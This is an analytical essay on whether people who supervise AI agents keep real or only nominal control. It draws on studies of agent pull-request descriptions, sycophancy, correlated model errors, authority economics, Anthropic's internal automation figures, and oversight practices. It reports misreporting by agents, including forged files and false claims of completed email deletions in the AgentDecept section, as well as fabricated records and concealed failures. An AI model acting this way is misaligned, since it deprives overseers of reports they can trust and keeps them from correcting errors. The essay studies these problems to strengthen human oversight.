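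In the August 2025 survey at Anthropic, 42% of respondents said they used Claude every day to understand existing code. Staff also went to Claude first with questions they used to ask colleagues. One respondent gave Claude firm directions on familiar subjects, but on unfamiliar ones often asked it to be the expert and set out the options. These people could still read the code or ask whoever wrote it, so the figure doesn't measure how many relied on Claude alone.

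### What summaries and plans leave out

Developers often read an agent's description of a change before the change itself. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared descriptions with code in 23,247 pull requests (proposals to change a shared program). They found a clear mismatch in 1.7%. They also classified 432 descriptions that matched the code only partly or not at all. Of these, 45.4% claimed changes the agent had not made, and 22.0% left out significant changes.

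A false claim is easier for a reviewer to catch than an omission because it gives them something to look for. Reviewers accepted 28.3% of the clearly mismatched requests, compared with 80.0% of the rest. They may have caught many of the problems, or the code in those requests may have been worse. The 1.7% is also rough, because it comes from a formula that uses clues such as whether a request that mentions tests in its description also changes a test file. In a sample that people had graded by hand, the formula missed 45% of the mismatches.

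Agents may be no worse than people at describing code changes. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions were at least as similar in meaning to the code as people's were, while *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents were slightly worse than people at summarizing a whole pull request. But similarity is a poor test for omissions. A description that covers nine out of ten changes will score well even if the missing one affects customers' refunds.

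Developers rely on plans in much the same way. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at one large technology company, for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Several treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do, and judged the work by the plan. "I don't care what it does in between," one said. Another had shipped a feature in Go, a language he had not known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line and thought they "looked legit", but admitted he was no judge of Go. A third developer insisted on understanding every line because colleagues relied on his knowledge of the code when making decisions.

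Reading the plan is a sensible way to save time if agents stick to their plans. The interviews don't show how often they do. One developer guessed that an agent was wrong 10% of the time about why it had done something, and said it sounded confident even when it was wrong.

### An explanation with the same mistake in it

A summary can describe the work accurately and still mislead if the agent misunderstood the task. Suppose the agent that builds the theatre's refund system treats postponed shows as cancelled. It writes and tests the code on that basis, then reports that everyone with a ticket for a cancelled show gets a refund. The manager will find the mistake only if she thinks to ask about postponed shows. Someone who worked in the box office would probably have brought them up.

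Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had one model mark other models' answers to multiple-choice questions by comparing them with its own. It marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overrated models that were less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. A system that checks its own work using the same mistaken assumption it used to do the work should do even worse, because it will mark every resulting error as right.

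### Agreement and fluency

AI systems also tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers with an AI system's help. When the system's feedback confirmed their guesses, people found the rule less often, but their confidence rose by 9.5 points on average. Confidence rose by a statistically equivalent 5.4 points with an ordinary GPT model given no special instructions. It fell by 20.6 points when the feedback went against people's guesses and by 56.8 points when they saw a random sequence.

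The call-centre manager who blamed long calls for his queues could be misled like this even if everything he read was true. If he asked an AI system how to shorten calls, it might give him a list of sound suggestions that made him more confident in his target. Someone who took the calls might have told him that he was asking the wrong question.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. The ratings measured how far each conversation could distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality. The potential came mostly from Claude endorsing what the user already believed, and rarely from Claude inventing facts. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate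 or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average.

These rates are mostly reassuring for people who supervise technical work. Fewer than 1% of conversations about software development had moderate or severe potential, compared with about 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle. But the method was designed to find cases such as persecution fantasies and scripted love letters, so it would probably have missed a conversation in which Claude politely endorsed a manager's mediocre target.

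In Sharma and colleagues' account, losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, or to judge and act by their own values. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS can still get where she wants to go. By that standard, a supervisor can forget how to write code without being disempowered, but she still needs to be able to tell whether an account of the code is true.

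Fluent writing makes it harder for supervisors to tell whether a report is accurate. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which people took a fluent style or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. A confused human subordinate often writes a confused report, though clear writing was never a reliable sign that the subordinate was right. An AI system can write just as clearly when it is wrong. Mitchell and colleagues think training could make this worse, though they have not tested the idea. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, and tired supervisors may approve whatever reads well, so training could come to favour confident reports that are easy to skim.

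### Reports that conceal failures

In all these cases, the system might be describing its work as accurately as it can, but agents sometimes give reports that contradict what they have just observed. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave nine models everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and other apps, then put them under pressure, for instance with an order from someone in authority or a file that would not open. In one task, the agent had to forward a return label to the user's friend, but the label was unreadable. One agent told the user this. Another wrote its own text file under the label's filename, sent it and reported that it had sent the label. The second agent scored higher for completing the task.

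The share of runs with a misleading report ranged from none of 472 for Claude Opus 5 to 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It was 1.7% for GPT-6 Astra and 15.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers designed the tasks to create a conflict, so these rates don't represent everyday use. Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the nine models tested, judged the reports. It judged only whether a report was misleading, so the results don't show that any model meant to deceive.

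For most models, the misleading reports were mainly false claims. Gemini 3.1 Pro once used all its allowed searches without deleting any emails, then reported deleting all the eligible ones. *DecepEval* (2026) concludes from three case studies that agents under such incentives more commonly withhold a problem they have recognised or overstate what they have finished. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents that failed to obtain a document, such as a medical record, then wrote their own and used it as if it were genuine.

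A user can catch the false claim about emails by opening the mailbox, but to catch a forged medical record, she would need the original or enough medical knowledge to notice something odd.

### How many errors get through

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that an overseer can intervene only if she understands enough to recognise when she should. Suppose a system handles 1,000 matters, makes errors in 50 of them and reports 20 of those errors, leaving the supervisor to find the other 30 by other means. If she understands enough to catch half of those, she misses 15, or 1.5% of all matters. If she understands only enough to catch a tenth, she misses 27, or 2.7%.

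| | Supervisor who catches half | Supervisor who catches a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the system reports | 20 | 20 |
| Errors she finds herself | 15 | 3 |
| Errors nobody finds | 15 | 27 |
| Error rate, as far as she knows | 3.5% | 2.3% |

Both supervisors receive the same reports, which read equally well. The one who knows less has more reason to be satisfied, because she thinks the system gets 2.3% of matters wrong. She may then decide to check less, as the accountants did when their software seemed to work.

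If the system reported more of its errors, say 80%, she would miss only 9, fewer than the better supervisor misses in the table. But she can't tell from the reports what share of the errors they include.

The calculation treats all errors as equally serious and equally easy to find. But a supervisor who learned the subject from the system would probably be worst at finding the errors that also affect the system's explanations.

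### Learning from the system

AI systems can also teach, and they will answer far more questions than a subordinate has time for. They can also let a supervisor inspect more of the work. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed has an agent trace the flow of data through a large change and diagram it, so that he can see whether the main parts are in place. The call-centre manager could have a system read thousands of transcripts, more than any team leader would have time to read, and describe what happens in the last seven minutes of a hard call.

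There is less evidence that this kind of help raises people's own understanding. Some Anthropic staff said Claude helped them explore unfamiliar code, but that is only their impression. The engineers who asked only about concepts and the Turkish students who got hints did about as well as people without AI, and the customer-support agents' lasting gain was in speed. All these people were also doing the work themselves, so the results may not apply to a supervisor who only reads the answers.

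A learner may also be unable to tell good advice from bad. A security engineer at Anthropic recalled that Claude had proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a talented junior engineer might suggest. According to Anthropic, only someone with judgment and experience could have recognised the problem.

### Asking a second model

A supervisor can ask a second AI system to check the first, which works best if the two make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had chosen among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched a third of the time. Across the datasets, errors overlapped more when the models came from the same company, shared an underlying design or were of similar size. Errors also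 overlapped more when both models were accurate, so a supervisor who picks the two best models may get a less independent check. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) likewise found that more accurate AI judges do not necessarily make more independent errors.

Adding more models may help less than it seems to, because different models can make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models was worth only about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were unrelated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

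A second model can still find errors the first one missed. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts generated by Claude. Two reviews by Claude, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper model from a third company did no better than Claude. The experiment was small, and Song could not fully verify the records of Claude's reviews.

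Since models share so many errors, a supervisor can often learn more when two of them disagree than when they agree. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that he gives two agents the same prompt and feels more confident if their answers are similar, though both could be making the same mistake. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes developers who have several agents help with a plan and use their disagreements to find gaps and weak assumptions. If the agents disagree about a fact, the supervisor needs another source to settle it, such as a log of what happened or a person who knows the work. But if one plan refunds customers for postponed shows and the other doesn't, the theatre's manager can see that she has a policy to decide, even if she can't read the code.

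## How would we know that human control had become nominal?

A theatre manager who works out her own policy on postponed shows has the same job title and the same right to decide as one who approves whatever the agent suggests. Their records may also look alike, because a manager who approves every proposal may know too little to object or may have a very good agent.

### Formal and real authority

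*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a principal has the right to choose among several projects, and an executor can propose one. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the executor with probability e. An informed principal picks the project she likes best. An uninformed principal accepts an informed executor's proposal, because some of the projects would be disastrous and she can't tell which. If neither is informed, they undertake no project.

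The executor therefore in effect decides (1 − E)e of the time:

| | Engaged principal | Detached principal |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the principal is informed (E) | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Chance that the executor is informed (e) | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| Principal decides | 60% | 10% |
| Executor in effect decides | 28% | 85.5% |
| Nothing happens | 12% | 4.5% |

Both principals have the same formal rights. The model also offers a reason why someone who can't judge a proposal would accept it, which the argument about detached goal-setters lacked. Accepting is sensible if the executor mostly wants the same things she does.

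Detachment can even leave the principal better off. Suppose the executor's favourite project is also hers with probability *a*, and is otherwise worth nothing to her. She gets her best project with probability E + (1 − E)e*a*. If *a* is 0.95, the engaged principal gets it 87% of the time and the detached one 91%, and the detached one also avoids the work of becoming informed. If *a* is 0.5, the figures are 74% and 53%. The two probabilities are equal when *a* is about 0.87.

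In this model, executors also work harder when the principal is less likely to overrule them, which is one reason e might rise as E falls. An AI agent presumably needs no such encouragement. Baum and colleagues think this part of the economics doesn't carry over to AI, because it assumes the executor has its own interests, which the principal must align through incentives. They worry instead that an agent may have acquired dispositions that differ from what its principal asked for, or may drift away from the request.

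If so, the principal needs to keep checking *a*, although the model is built on the assumption that she knows it. She can compare her own choice with the executor's only when both are informed, which happens in 42 of every 100 decisions for the engaged principal and in 9 or 10 for the detached one. If their choices differ in a tenth of those cases, the engaged principal sees about four disagreements per 100 decisions and the detached one about one. The detached principal therefore has much less evidence that the executor shares her aims, even though she depends much more on his sharing them.

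### Does inspection still teach?

Two papers from 2026 disagree about whether someone who oversees AI agents can stay informed. Mitchell and colleagues think overseeing agents makes people worse at it. The overseer has to pursue her own aim, grant permissions, check the agent's steps and foresee their consequences, while the agent produces material faster than she can read it. She ends up approving one request after another without paying much attention. She also has fewer occasions to look for evidence or weigh alternatives herself, so the abilities she needs for the job decline.

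The position paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. It replies that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person is supposed to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The paper reports no experiment of its own. Much of its evidence comes from people who used automation to do their work, so it is hard to separate the effect of overseeing from the effect of no longer practising.

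Baum and colleagues think people can keep control through a "normative agenda", the purposes, values and limits they give an agent beforehand, as long as they revise it after inspecting the agent's work. In their example, a research leader's agent declines meetings for her. Students tend to ask at short notice, when the slot has already gone, so each refusal is reasonable. But over a week, most of the people it turns away are students. When she sees the pattern, she realises she has a commitment to mentoring that she never wrote down, and adds it to the agenda.

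Baum and colleagues take seriously the charge that this kind of human control is an illusion. Agendas, logs and records of revisions look like control whether or not anybody exercises it, and an organisation can produce them just to satisfy a regulator. They answer that an agenda that gives reasons differs from a checklist, and that reading a week of decisions for a pattern differs from filing them. The principal also has to answer to the people affected, even when she was not at fault. They admit that none of this prevents the illusion, and claim only that it makes the illusion "identifiable when it occurs".

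A principal who no longer understands the work is badly placed to recognize that their control has become nominal. The duty to answer to others helps most here, because a student who can't get a meeting may complain without knowing anything about the agent. Baum and colleagues accept that their scheme demands a lot of time and attention, and that a principal without support will fail at it. They think the owners of a high-risk system should put off using it if nobody can usefully inspect it.

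Baum et al. and Mitchell et al. agree that approving every action doesn't work and that agents should hand some decisions back. They disagree about whether the person inspecting still learns from it. Baum et al. describe inspection as the way a principal learns from experience, while Mitchell et al. expect her to skim.

In the meetings example, inspection is easy because the research leader knows her students from teaching them and anyone can read a calendar. Inspecting software is harder. In the noughts-and-crosses experiment, even the students who approved the agent's changes file by file understood their code less well than the average student without an agent. The experiment lasted one session, whereas Baum and colleagues expect learning over many rounds. Nobody seems to have tested whether a goal-setter who only inspects knows more after the twentieth round than after the first.

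In practice, whether anyone could tell that control had become nominal may depend on how much there is to read. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. An inspector therefore has to read a sample, and what she learns depends on who or what picks it.

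### Who plans and leads at AI laboratories

Companies that build AI use it heavily, so they should be among the first places where control becomes nominal, if it does. Their figures mostly describe how much the AI does. Over six months of 2025, design and planning grew to a tenth of Claude Code use at Anthropic. In the same period, the longest run of actions that Claude took without human input rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2, and human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1.

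In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how far Claude automates the company's research and development. It uses a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works entirely alone. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude led about 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and did none of it entirely alone, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report.

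Anthropic based the index on about 15,000 tasks sampled from its July records. Claude investigated how staff carried out each task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level, so the company's estimate of how much it relies on Claude comes largely from Claude. People also inspect few transcripts. Monitoring systems flag about 100,000 a week for further checks, and roughly the 50 with the highest priority reach a person. That may be a sensible use of people's time, but the reviewers see only what the monitors rank as most worrying, so they would learn little about ordinary work that slightly misses its goal.

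Later figures support the same conclusion. By August 2026, agents directed by employees worked six hours for every hour employees worked, and Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* gives a ratio of 19 to 1 for research teams. Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to Anthropic's code in September, according to the share-offering documents described in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the filing doesn't define "contribution" or specify how much of the code people edited before using it.

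None of this has to reduce anyone's control over goals. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, and argue that people can lose it at one level and keep it at a higher one. An engineer may have no idea how a function works and still decide what the product should do. OpenAI similarly said in September 2026 that people still set its research priorities.

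Anthropic came closer to measuring the choice of goals when it looked at research sessions in which a person had chosen what to do next, and asked whether a model would have chosen better. gentic.news reports that the best model's choice won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But the blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* explains that the company had picked moments when the researcher took a wrong turn, and that the judge was another Claude model, which could see how things turned out. A model that beats people only about half the time when they have gone wrong is probably well behind them overall. Still, the rise suggests that researchers will have more reason to accept models' proposals, and the comparison can't show whether they would know when to reject them.

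Outsiders have begun to check such claims. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research and reported in November 2026 that people remained in control of it. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic redacted much of the report, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In May, METR (2026) had thought that a staff survey Anthropic used in a risk report provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* says public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy,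 voluntary releases of information from companies".

### Where the next supervisors come from

The people now directing Claude mostly learned to judge research and code by doing the work themselves. Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, said the company was hiring more people with long experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*. Experienced researchers used to need large teams to run their experiments, and now Claude can run them. Clark's remark supports premise 2, because his company is hiring more people for judgment they acquired by doing the work.

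Anthropic is also hiring relatively fewer people who have yet to acquire this understanding. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* cites a study by Wilmers and colleagues, which found that juniors fell from 27% to 9% of technical hires, and from 21% to 14% of technical staff since early 2025. In an April survey, roughly one in three managers of machine-learning teams, and one in five in software engineering, said AI had led them to hire less.

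A falling share doesn't necessarily mean fewer juniors. Anthropic tripled in size in a year, and if its technical hiring had tripled too, 9% of the new total would be as many people as 27% of the old one. The company can also recruit people who learned their trade elsewhere. But if most employers do that, fewer people learn the trade anywhere, and the shortage appears only when today's experienced staff retire. Bainbridge had the same concern about the operators who would follow the first generation in automated plants.

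Juniors who do get hired may learn differently. A senior engineer at Anthropic said in 2025 that he was sad juniors brought him fewer questions, but that they got better answers and learned faster. If he is right, a smaller group of juniors could still produce enough good supervisors. But he was judging how quickly they learned, and they may be learning to work with Claude without learning when to overrule it. Wilmers and colleagues found that hiring managers now put more emphasis on autonomy and judgment and less on technical expertise, but managers can hire for judgment only if people still have ways to develop it.

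### Testing for nominal control

Counts of code, hours and tasks show how much an AI system does. To find out whether a goal-setter still has real authority, an organisation would have to test what she contributes.

A test could start with how often a supervisor changes a proposal for reasons the system did not supply. Suppose a theatre manager reviews 200 of an agent's proposals in a year and changes 20. In 18 of those cases, the agent had already raised the doubt or listed the alternative she chose. In the other two, she acted on something a customer had told her. She therefore changed 10% of the proposals, but only 1% because of something she knew independently of the agent. A low figure doesn't prove that she is ignorant, since a very good agent would leave her little to add. The figure would also stop being informative if her employer rewarded her for raising it, because she could easily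 make pointless changes. Mitchell and colleagues warn that any such measure of an overseer's behaviour is subject to Goodhart's law and can turn into workplace surveillance.

A supervisor may find few problems because the agent is good or because she doesn't understand the work. Planted errors help to show which, because whoever planted them knows there was something to find. For a supervisor who only sets goals, they should be errors of purpose, such as a refund plan that treats postponed shows as cancelled. An organisation needs a fair number of them, because if she catches 17 out of 20, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 97%. It also needs someone who knows the work well enough to invent realistic errors, and a way to remove those she misses before they reach customers.

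Another test is whether a supervisor can predict results. Before a new policy takes effect, and before seeing the system's forecast, she writes down what she expects. Say the call-centre manager predicts that the share of callers who ring back will rise from 10% to 12%, and it rises to 15%. He was 3 points out, but assuming no change would have been 5 points out, so he understood something about the policy's effect. One prediction could be luck, so he would need to make many. Some results are unpredictable for everyone, so the fairest comparison is with a person who takes the calls. This test could also help settle the dispute about inspection. If inspecting an agent's work teaches the inspector, the inspector's predictions should improve from round to round, allowing for any change in how predictable the work is.

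Finally, an organisation can check whether goals change after surprises. Chin and colleagues count being unable to re-set a goal as a way of losing control. Rawlinson kept his goal on the Somme after learning that the German dugouts were intact, so a goal-setter can know the relevant facts and still fail this test. Changing goals too readily is also a failure, and Chin and colleagues include giving up after the first setback. An unchanged goal is no cause for concern if nothing unexpected has happened, so the organisation also has to record surprises, by noting each result that fell far from the goal-setter's written prediction. If there were ten surprises in a year and her goal never changed, she should be able to explain why. She may have just as little real authority if she changed it every time to whatever the system suggested next.

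## Which practices keep goal-setters in contact with the work?

A goal-setter who does badly on these tests may be out of touch with the work for any of several reasons, and each calls for a different remedy. Practice can restore a faded ability, but a manager who can still do the work as it was done twenty years ago needs instead to see how it is done now. A newcomer who never learned the work needs to spend time doing it. Someone who has approved a thousand changes to a program since she last understood it may mainly need better tools.

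### Doing some of the work

Bainbridge suggested that operators of an automated plant control it by hand for a short period in each shift. If managers found this laughable, she wrote, they would have to provide a simulator instead. Operators may be keener on manual control than managers are, since she knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night to stop operators from switching it to manual.

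Aviation regulators have given airlines similar advice. In a safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions permit, at least occasionally for a whole departure or arrival. The captain decides when it is safe. The FAA's circular *Flightpath Management* (2022) adds that manual flying can include navigating without the moving map or the flight computer. It also describes a pattern, in accident and incident reports, of poor reasoning by pilots who made errors while flying by hand in unusual situations. Casner's 747 pilots had kept their hand skills but lost some of their reasoning skills, so pilots who practise only steering may be neglecting the skills that need more practice.

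Some evidence suggests that practice helps people keep or regain their skills. RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), an advisory from a regional safety group for the Americas, describes an experiment by Haslbeck and Hoermann in which 126 airline pilots flew a simulated approach using only basic instruments. Short-haul pilots, who take off and land more often, flew more accurately than long-haul pilots. The two groups may have differed in other ways, since pilots were not randomly assigned to their aircraft. The advisory also cites a thesis by Puentes, who reported that after a break pilots could regain up to 75% of their proficiency within five minutes of practice. That would support the Anthropic engineer's expectation that his coding skills would come back, at least those he had once learned well.

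Simulators let people practise faults that would be too dangerous to create in a real aircraft or plant. Bainbridge thought that a primitive simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that people need a realistic one to learn fast reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she also recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies. Pilots repeat the standard exercises so often that the FAA worries they may do well only on those. The agency suggests surprising them, for example with a visual approach from 20 miles out without automatic thrust or help from air traffic control.

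A simulator is less useful to a goal-setter, because its designer has already decided what matters. If the call-centre manager had commissioned one when he believed calls were much alike, it would have given him a series of 3-minute calls.

*Anthropic Publishes Internal Research* (2025), an online summary of the company's staff study, reports that several software engineers deliberately do tasks without Claude to keep their skills, and adds that this shouldn't be necessary in a healthy workflow. Fortune's *AI is boosting productivity* (2026) suggests that other white-collar workers may also set aside some work to do without AI. Neither gives evidence that this practice helps. The nearest evidence comes from the students who learned to plan flights. Those who alternated between software and hand calculation lost less skill than those who used only software.

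Goal-setters probably need a different kind of practice from pilots. A theatre manager who handled ten refund requests from start to finish would see the cases a refund policy has to cover. She would learn less about the policy by writing part of the refund program, unless she wrote the part that decides who gets a refund.

### Going to look

A commander who can't fight alongside his troops can use what van Creveld called a "directed telescope", a trusted officer who reports to him from outside the chain of command. *The Directed Telescope* (Griffin, 1991), a US Army study of several famous commanders and their liaison officers, calls this a traditional element of effective command. Field Marshal Montgomery, for example, sent young officers to the fighting units each day in 1944 and 1945 and heard their reports in the evening.

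When a liaison officer reports directly, less is lost than when news passes through several levels, though he may still miss things. Like Lossberg, he also has less reason to soften bad news. But the practice takes able officers away from other work, and it can be dangerous. One of Montgomery's liaison officers, John Poston, died in an ambush in the last weeks of the war. The evidence for the practice comes mostly from commanders who won, and many who lost also had aides.

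Toyota expects managers to go and see the work themselves, a practice it calls *genchi genbutsu*, roughly "the actual place and the actual thing". Jeffrey Liker describes in *The Toyota Way* (2004) how Taiichi Ohno, who developed the company's production system, would draw a chalk circle on the factory floor and have a manager stand in it for hours, watching. Liker also tells of Yuji Yokoya, the chief engineer for a new version of the Sienna minivan, who drove more than 50,000 miles around North America before deciding what the car should be like. He felt the crosswinds on bridges, struggled to turn in the narrow streets of Santa Fe, and saw how much Americans eat and drink on the road.

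Yokoya's trip is an unusually clear case of contact changing a goal, but he went to see how people used minivans, not how Toyota built them. The people who kept an obsolete requirement for the B61 bomb also needed knowledge of a product's use rather than its production. A manager can spend his whole career in the factory and still lack that knowledge.

Some executives take customers' calls. *Working Backwards* (2021), by the former Amazon executives Colin Bryar and Bill Carr, describes a programme in which office staff regularly spend time in customer service. When Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, took his turn, the agent beside him guessed that a caller wanted to return a piece of garden furniture before she had explained why she was ringing. The agent knew that this product kept arriving damaged and could have reported it in a sentence, but apparently had nobody to tell. Amazon later gave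 its agents a way to take a faulty product off sale.

Stories like these come from admirers and former insiders, and a randomised trial was less encouraging. Anita Tucker and Sara Singer studied 19 randomly chosen hospitals whose senior managers visited wards for 18 months to ask staff about problems. They reported in *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around* (2015) that the programme, on average, lowered staff ratings of performance. Units did better if they started with easy problems, or if a senior manager was responsible for getting problems solved. Visits may therefore do harm when managers hear about problems but don't act on them. The trial didn't examine whether the managers set better goals afterwards.

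Hosts can also stage what a visitor sees. Mao Zedong's doctor, Li Zhisui, wrote in his memoirs that in 1958 officials had peasants dig up rice from distant fields and replant it beside the railway, so that Mao would see a huge harvest from his train. The plants stood so close together that they needed electric fans to keep from rotting. The trip left Mao worse informed than if he had stayed at home and doubted the reports. Visitors are harder to deceive if they choose the place at the last minute. Staying all day, as Ohno's managers did, also helps, because few people can keep up a performance for a whole shift.

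Another danger is that goal-setters who go to see the work start giving orders. Van Creveld describes American company commanders in Vietnam who fought with their battalion commander circling above them in a helicopter, the brigade commander above him, and the division commander higher still. Christopher Abel, a US Coast Guard officer, similarly argued in *Controlling C3* that a commander on the scene acts less boldly if he knows that someone 6,000 miles away can countermand him. If he then waits for instructions instead of using what he knows, the goal-setter sees more of the work but loses the local judgment she was relying on.

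An organisation can reduce this risk by letting visitors report but not give orders. It then loses the speed that made Lossberg so useful to the German army.

### Rotation

Visits and occasional practice mostly help people who already know the work. People who never learned it need more time with it. The Prussian general staff, and later the German one, sent its officers back to regiments between staff posts. An officer who had planned marches would spend a year or more commanding the troops who carried them out. Each time, the staff lost an experienced planner and the regiment got a commander who was out of practice.

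Other armies admired and copied the German staff, but its record suggests that regimental duty taught its officers only some of what they needed to know. They were much better at planning campaigns than at judging which wars Germany could win. Their 1914 plan was to attack France through Belgium, which helped bring Britain into the war. A year with an infantry battalion would teach an officer how far tired men can walk in a day, but not how the British government would respond to an invasion of Belgium.

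Companies rotate staff for similar reasons. Campion, Cheraskin and Stevens surveyed 255 people in the finance department of a large pharmaceutical company for *Career-Related Antecedents and Outcomes of Job Rotation* (1994). Employees thought rotation had improved their knowledge of the business, but it also had drawbacks, including lower productivity while people learned their new jobs. Those who moved more often were promoted faster, though the company may have moved the people it already thought well of. The study relied on what people said they had learned, so it can't show that they made better decisions.

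Mitchell and colleagues propose two kinds of rotation for people who oversee AI agents. Overseers could move between different tasks, which would mainly prevent fatigue, or between versions of the same task with and without AI. Rotation of the second kind could also teach newcomers the work, if an employer will pay a junior to spend a week on a task an agent could finish in an hour.

### Tools that make people think

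Mitchell and colleagues also want the tools themselves to keep overseers thinking, through a set of measures they call cognitive scaffolding. Some add deliberate friction, such as requiring an overseer to record her own decision before she sees the agent's recommendation, or to say what evidence would change her mind. Others help her catch up after she has been away, for instance by grouping related changes so she can review a finished piece of work instead of approving dozens of separate steps.

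The theatre's agent could ask the manager to spend a few minutes writing down her refund policy before it shows her its own draft. If she writes that customers get their money back when a show doesn't take place, and the agent's draft mentions postponed shows, she may notice that she hadn't considered them. But if neither of them thinks of postponed shows, the exercise won't reveal the gap.

The paper reports no trial of these measures, and earlier experiments give reason to doubt one of them. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina had people make choices about nutrition with advice that appeared to come from an AI system. When people saw a recommendation and an explanation first, they chose better but learned nothing. The same happened when they made their own choice before seeing the advice, which is much like recording a decision in advance.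 They learned only when they got the explanation without the recommendation and had to work out the answer. Along with the Turkish students' results, this suggests that a tool can teach people if it leaves them something to work out.

Users may dislike tools that discourage them from relying too much on AI. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people prefer systems that don't, and a company that sells agents has an obvious reason to satisfy that preference.

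Another approach is to show people how the parts of a system fit together while an agent changes it. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) presents a coding tool that displays a map beside the usual chat with an agent. Each box represents something the program does, such as detecting duplicate payments, and labelled arrows show how the boxes affect each other. The map updates after each change and highlights what the agent changed. A developer can click on a box for details or use it to request a change.

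The researchers randomly gave eight developers the tool with the map and eight the same tool without it. Everyone had 15 minutes for each of three tasks, which built on each other, and then took a test on the program. All 16 completed all the tasks correctly. The medians were:

| Measure | With the map | Chat only |
|---|---|---|
| Main comprehension score, out of 16 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Points for how parts relate, out of 18 | 7.5 | 4.0 |
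| Points for where code is, out of 5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Extra minutes on the later tasks, compared with the first | 0.4 | 4.5 |

The map made almost no difference to the main score, which was low in both groups. Developers with the map seemed to know more about how the parts relate and less about where to find the code. That would suit someone who sets goals, because she needs to know what else a change will affect and can leave the agent to find the file. But with so few participants, chance could explain both differences, and the researchers split the scores this way only as an exploratory analysis. Claude Opus 5 marked the answers, and no person checked its marks independently.

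The difference in pace is harder to put down to chance. The developers without the map slowed down as the program grew, while those with it did not, perhaps because they had less to work out again. But all eight developers with the map admitted accepting at least some of the agent's changes without really checking them. They also typed 43 of their 47 requests into the chat, so they mostly looked at the map rather than making requests through it.

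Balepur and colleagues suggest that agents could discourage lazy requests and write more readable code. In their noughts-and-crosses experiment, people who pasted in the task description as a prompt tended to understand their code less well, and people whose agent had written simpler code tended to understand it better. These are only correlations, and a student who pasted in the task may already have been less interested in it. An agent that refused might just annoy them.

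### Why the practices decay

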